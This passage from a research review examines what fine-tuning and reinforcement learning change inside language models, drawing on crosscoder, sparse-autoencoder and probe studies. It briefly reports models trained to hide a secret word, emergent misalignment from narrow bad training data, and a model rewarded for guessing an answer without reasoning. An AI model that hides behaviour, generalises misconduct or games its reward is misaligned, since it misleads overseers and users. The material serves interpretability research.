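In September 2026, He, Li and colleagues trained language models to maintain data structures such as lists and search trees (*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*). Some models practised single operations, such as inserting one number, while others practised sequences of operations. Practising single operations helped little with sequences, but practising sequences also improved performance on single operations. The difference was largest when a task required the model to combine the results of separate branches.

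A model that does individual steps well may still fail at a long task, for two reasons. Errors accumulate over the sequence, and the middle of the task can present situations that rarely come up when the model practices single steps. If the practice covers those situations well, the probability of failing a task with T steps is at most about T times the error rate per step, but this limit is higher if the coverage is poor.

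Accumulated errors can make pass@k results misleading, just as they make exact-match scores jump. On 100-step problems, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a pass@1024 of only about 3%. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it solves 37% of them on the first attempt. The improvement would look like a new ability, even though the model would be carrying out the same steps in the same order. This can't explain the result of the circuit experiment, because every success beyond the token limit contained a compressed step.

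### What new mathematics can show

AI systems have also produced results that no person had found. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* reports that another internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems by August. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

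Specialists have judged the novelty of these results differently. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* says the tools in the unit-distance result were already known, but their use in this area appeared to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". But after OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the AI had invented a completely new construction.

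Both judgements compare a proof with what mathematicians knew, but whether a trained model has new representations depends on how it compares with an earlier version of itself. Someone who multiplies two random 50-digit numbers will almost certainly get a product that nobody has written down before, using only the multiplication they learned at school. Likewise, every proof in Lean is a sequence of steps allowed by fixed rules. A simple program that listed all possible proofs in order of length would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, without representing anything about numbers.

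A program that tried every possible proof would take impossibly long, so a model that finds one must have good ways of choosing what to try. The proof alone doesn't show whether the model learned these in pretraining or reinforcement learning, or whether they involve new primitives or new compositions of old ones. A new construction in the proof may not be stored in the model's weights. A model can define an object in its written reasoning, refer back to it for thousands of steps, and retain no trace of it when it starts the next problem.

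The novelty of a result also depends on where people had looked. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that progress on the unit-distance problem was probably slow because people believed the conjecture was true. A model that searched for a counterexample could find something new to mathematics with methods experts already had. Researchers would have to compare the model's internal workings at different checkpoints to learn whether training gave it a new representation, and outsiders can't do that with OpenAI's internal models.

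## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change inside the model

Outsiders can compare a model's internal workings before and after post-training if its developer has published both sets of weights. The first such comparisons found little that was new. In 2024 Jain and colleagues reported that fine-tuning, or further training of a pretrained model, mostly changes how much a model relies on components it already has. The same year Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, or keeping track of things a text has mentioned, and found that fine-tuning strengthened existing circuits. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite both results but think there is still no conclusive evidence that this holds in general. Much of the research, they note, looked at toy models or at one particular circuit, and a study of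 one existing circuit can't find new ones elsewhere in the network.

### Comparing a base model with a chat model

Minder and colleagues searched more broadly. They compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the chat version, which Google had trained further to answer users' messages. They fitted a crosscoder to activations from the middle layer of both models, so that each latent had one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. The lengths of the two directions give the latent a score:

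Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A latent used only for the chat model scores 1, one used only for the base model scores 0, and one whose vectors are equally long in both scores ½. With the usual sparsity penalty, 3,176 latents scored at least 0.9. Earlier researchers had suggested that fine-tuning introduced the concepts behind these "chat-only" latents. Minder and colleagues found that most of them were also present in the base model, and that the sparsity penalty had hidden this in two ways.

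The first is called *complete shrinkage*. The training penalty grows with the size of a latent's contribution, so leaving out a small contribution can give a lower total loss. If a feature contributes an amount c to a model's activations, the crosscoder is trained to find the amount m that minimises (c − m)² + λm, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value is c − λ/2, or zero if c is less than λ/2. Suppose λ = 1 and a feature contributes 1.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The crosscoder assigns it 1.0 and 0, which makes it look chat-only, although the base model has it at about a quarter of the strength.

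In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses a separate latent for each model to represent a concept that both models share. If the concept has a direction of length 1 in both models, one shared latent incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) whenever the concept is fully active. Two separate latents incur λ × 1 + λ × 1, which is the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents that pointed in the same direction even though one looked chat-only and the other base-only.

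To expose false chat-only latents, they take the latent's direction in the chat model and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations h_base:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the latent's activity on the text x. They calculate β_chat in the same way and divide the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means the direction is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. They also apply this test, called latent scaling, separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A shrunken feature appears in the part it misses, while a decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction because other latents have supplied it.

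A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely avoids both problems. It keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text, with no penalty on the length of a direction. Splitting a concept in two therefore uses up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents in the crosscoder trained with this rule passed the scaling test.

Many of these latents are relevant to a chat model's job. One activates when the user says something false. Another activates on personal questions, reaching 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusal, each with a different trigger. One of these activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates on stereotypes, and was strongly active for a hostile remark about French people but not at all for a question about building a bomb.

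The latents also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 latents by Δ and compared the top half with the bottom half. Near the start of an answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% there and 59% over full answers. But the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over full answers than the dictionary did, so the latents are far from a complete list of what changed.

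It is harder to say whether the chat-only latents are new explicit variables. About 40% of them are active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Pretraining did little to reward storing information at these markers, and the chat model may have learned to collect there what the base model already encoded at other positions. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active in different situations. Latent scaling also tests only the chat model's direction, so it would miss a feature that the base model encodes in another direction. A more direct test would train a probe on the base model's activations, at any position in the text, to predict when the chat model's latent is active.

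### Narrow fine-tuning

Chat training changes a model's behaviour in many ways at once. When fine-tuning has a narrow purpose, such as teaching one false fact, it may change the activations so little that a crosscoder spends its limited number of active latents on features the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the loss that concerns only the difference between the models:

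‖(b − a) − (W_tuned − W_base) z‖²

The vectors a and b are activations from the base and fine-tuned models, and the matrices W contain the latents' directions in each model. The crosscoder reserves a fifth of its latents for shared features. These are set to zero in the code z, so they can't help to explain the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then run both models on all the answers.

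They tried the method on ten models that other researchers had given unusual behaviours, such as hiding a secret word. Adding or subtracting the latents' directions could produce or suppress the behaviours, and this worked better than using latents from earlier kinds of crosscoder. Methods that use no dictionary did about as well. In one model, which had acquired a preference from training on sequences of numbers, a latent responded both to words about cats and to numbers such as scores. The base model must already have represented cats and numbers, so this latent could reflect a new composition, although a small dictionary may also merge unrelated features to save space.

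Kassem and colleagues also propose adding a latent's direction to the base model. If the base model then shows the behaviour, its later layers could already produce it, and fine-tuning only had to activate the direction. They cite earlier evidence of this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. Directions that controlled this behaviour existed in both models, but only the fine-tuned model activated them reliably.

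### Reinforcement learning and the format of answers

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a single sparse autoencoder to track features through reinforcement learning. They fitted it to activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 12 later checkpoints, then measured how active each latent was at every checkpoint. The model was learning to solve maths problems and earned a reward only if it gave the correct answer and marked that answer in the required way.

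Few latents changed much, and the largest changes were in the late layers. Latents for arithmetic operators, new paragraphs, the start of a new step and the edges of formulas became more active. Latents for the people, objects and units in a problem became less active. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model, without any reinforcement learning:

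| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Accuracy more than tripled on the measure that determines the reward, but most of the gain came from models marking answers they could already work out. The small differences in the middle column could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals imply a test of only about 120 problems. Du and colleagues reproduced the main effect of this training by adding a few fixed directions, which is strong evidence that the effect needed no new mechanism.

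A separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 29 school maths problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. This fits what Yue and colleagues found with pass@k, but the problems were fairly easy for the base model, which solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average. The result gives little evidence about problems that a base model solves once in 100,000 attempts.

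Some of their other results are harder to explain as formatting. When training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30% to 41%. When the researchers removed a set of arithmetic latents from the trained model, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 36% to 24%, while removing a set of formatting latents made almost no difference. But holding the arithmetic latents at a fixed level in the base model raised its accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The trained model kept these latents active throughout its answer, whereas their activity in the base model gradually faded. The base model had the latents but apparently needed a process for keeping them active at the right times to use them well. Learning such a process could count as a new composition of directions already in the dictionary.

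Putting worked examples in the prompt produced some of the same improvement as reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, the examples raised a base model's accuracy from 40% to 75%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 76%. On harder competition problems, the examples raised it from 36% to 45%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61%. Prompting can therefore account for nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on the easier problems, but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

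### Thirteen features that seem to appear from nothing

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that reinforcement learning built reasoning behaviours the base model lacked. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems for 58 steps and followed 24,576 latents through 29 checkpoints. It used a temporal sparse autoencoder, which encourages some latents to stay steady from one token to the next. It scored each latent by comparing its share of the activity on a list of reasoning words with its share on all other tokens. Thirteen latents started with scores near zero and rose steadily, and the paper presents these as the new behaviours.

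One of these latents is described as responding to the phrase "The final answer is", one to openings such as "Identify the condition", one to "we can write", and one to verbs such as "test" and "start". They seem less like new reasoning than like the answer markers and step boundaries that Du and colleagues classed as formatting. The two studies may have observed much the same change and interpreted it differently.

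The number of apparently new features also turned out to be a poor guide to ability. The study divided the training problems according to how often the base model solved them in eight attempts, trained a separate model on each group, and counted the latents that rose with one group but not with the others:

| Training problems | Latents that rose only with this group | Average score on five maths tests |
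|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 30.9 |
| Solved in all eight attempts | 5 | 33.6 |
| Solved in at least one attempt | 4 | 38.1 |
| Solved in none | 35 | 31.9 |

Training on the hardest problems produced by far the most new latents and the smallest improvement. A few of the 35 new latents were clearly connected to proofs, such as one that promoted "implies" and "conclude", but according to the paper, most of the others were statistical artefacts.

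On hard problems, training can also reward the model for a lucky guess. In one geometry problem, the model earned a reward by giving the answer 40 without reasoning. Training on that problem alone shortened the average answer from 511 tokens to 46 and lowered accuracy on a standard set of competition problems from 65% to 48%.

### What a fixed dictionary can show

A fixed dictionary can represent a change only along its own directions. Suppose it contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and training changes an activation from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 3). The coefficients are 2 and 1 both before and after training. The new component appears only in the squared reconstruction error, which rises from 0 to 9.

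Du and colleagues reduced this problem by including the later checkpoints when they fitted their dictionary, so that it could learn any strong new feature. They reported that the dictionary left 52.1% of the variance unexplained at the start and 53.9% at the end, which makes a large new component outside the dictionary unlikely. But a small one could account for some of the extra 1.8 percentage points, or could have replaced something else in the half of the variance that the dictionary never explained. Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features.

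The opposite mistake is to treat an inactive latent as a missing feature. Both studies used autoencoders that keep only the most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. Du and colleagues' dictionary keeps 32. If the 32nd strongest latent has a strength of 1.0, the dictionary records a latent at 0.9 as zero. If training then raises the weaker latent to 1.1 and the others stay the same, its recorded strength jumps from 0 to 1.1, although its actual strength rose by only 22%.

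Training may only have strengthened features that the model already had. The paper rules this out because none of the 13 latents was appreciably active at the early checkpoints, but they could have been active just below the cut-off. The study also fitted its dictionary to the final checkpoint alone, so an earlier model might have encoded the same features in directions that the dictionary lacks. A probe could check both possibilities.

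### Tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used probes as well as autoencoders. They trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could work out the best moves in every position and label each one exactly. After training, the models chose a best move in 27 to 76% of positions, depending on the model and training method. The untrained models did so in 0.4 to 8.0%, even when forced to use the required answer format, so format can't explain most of this gain.

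No linear probe on the best model's activations changed its score by more than 0.005 during training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From the start, the probes identified perfectly whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal. They were less accurate at identifying strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, and at recognising positions that are rotations or reflections of one another.

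Training changed how prominent each property was. In a middle layer, the stage of the game became a main dimension along which the positions differed, while whose turn it was became less prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to rely more on information already explicit in the prompt rather than developing new strategic concepts. The models also chose corresponding moves in rotated or reflected positions only about 57% of the time.

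This is better evidence against new explicit variables than a dictionary can provide, but it doesn't explain why the models' play improved. Choosing good moves takes more than a count of the full squares. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning, and tested only properties the researchers had chosen. The models may have computed threats while writing their answers, or computed a property that the probes didn't test.

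A further experiment suggests that the more prominent property did not determine the move. The researchers took 100 pairs of positions with different best moves and copied the activations for one position into the model while it was choosing a move for the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the best move for the copied position in 66 cases. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So anyone who looks only for the largest change in a middle layer may miss the change that improves performance.

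### Why reinforcement learning helps with other tasks

Reinforcement learning on maths can improve a model's answers to questions about science or everyday life, whereas imitation of worked solutions sometimes harms them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same base models both ways on the same maths problems. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base:

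| Training | Competition maths | Everyday knowledge | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| Imitation | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |

The everyday questions have five options, so the base model scored about as well as random guessing would. The larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on them before further training and 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Much of the smaller model's gain may have come from learning to answer such questions properly rather than from new knowledge or reasoning.

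Shi and colleagues fitted one crosscoder to the base model and both trained models. Many latents belonged almost entirely to the model trained by imitation, but few belonged almost entirely to the one trained by reinforcement learning. However, the crosscoder used the kind of sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues found to create false model-specific latents. The penalty was the same for both trained models, so the contrast between them may well be real, but the number of new features is unreliable. Shi and colleagues also report that the most distinctive latents settle early under imitation and keep changing under reinforcement learning. This is harder to assess because they fitted a separate crosscoder to each checkpoint, so the latents at one checkpoint need not correspond to those at another.

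To find out what helps on other tasks, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained by reinforcement learning got right. Across five sets of questions, the same 50 latents were more active in the trained version of the smaller model, and 16 in the larger one. Setting these latents to zero in the trained models made between 14% and 46% of the correct answers wrong. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it.

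These effects look larger than they are because the test used only questions the base model had got wrong. Any disturbance to the model could only raise its score, and guessing again among four options would be right a quarter of the time. Some of the gains are no bigger than that. The 56% gain on science questions is much bigger, so it is better evidence that the base model could already use these latents. A comparison with equally strong changes to random latents would make the results easier to judge.

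### Teaching a model new concepts

In all these reinforcement learning studies, the training data gave the model no new facts to learn. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately added knowledge. They took 500 concrete and 500 abstract concepts from two existing datasets and looked up facts about each in ConceptNet, a database of relations such as "a dog can run". They gave each concept an invented name, then continued the pretraining of four language models on sentences stating, for example, that a "velnar" can run and has four legs. They then tested the models with sentences worded differently from those in training.

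At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for each concept's circuit, a small set of connections that preserved at least 70% of the model's performance on that concept. The circuits quickly became denser during the first one and a half epochs (passes through the training data) and changed little after about five. Concepts with denser circuits tended to be learned better, with a rank correlation of about 0.45. The model also forgot these concepts more when the researchers then trained it on unrelated biographies.

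Concepts with similar meanings interfered with one another. GPT-2 Large gave the right completions an average probability of 0.58 when it learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, and 0.76 when it learned a concept with the 100 least similar ones. One would expect this if the model attached the invented names to features it already had, since similar concepts would share many of those features and their names would be easy to confuse. But similar concepts could also interfere if the model built a new representation for each.

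The experiment doesn't require a new primitive, because a model that already represents dogs can learn what a velnar is by connecting the name with running, legs and other familiar properties. That connection is a new composition. If the model also comes to encode "this is a velnar" for later layers to use, it may have made a new variable explicit. A denser circuit doesn't show whether this happened, because density measures the number of connections, not what they represent. A harder test would use concepts whose properties are also unfamiliar, such as zero, which Zeng and colleagues' models failed to derive on their own.

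Neologism learning is an extreme case of adding a new label, because it trains only a new word's vector and leaves the rest of the model frozen. The vector can lie anywhere in the input space, including places no existing word occupies, so it may produce behaviour that nobody has managed to get with ordinary prompts.

The same method could help test claims about post-training. If a single new vector can make the frozen base model do what a fine-tuned model does, fine-tuning didn't need to build new mechanisms for that behaviour. The vector might supply a little of the solution itself, but its capacity is small. In a model with 8 billion weights and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it would contain about one two-millionth as many numbers as the rest of the network. Failure to find such a vector would be less informative, because the behaviour might depend on activating existing features at many different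 moments, as with the arithmetic latents that Du and colleagues couldn't make useful by holding them at a fixed level.
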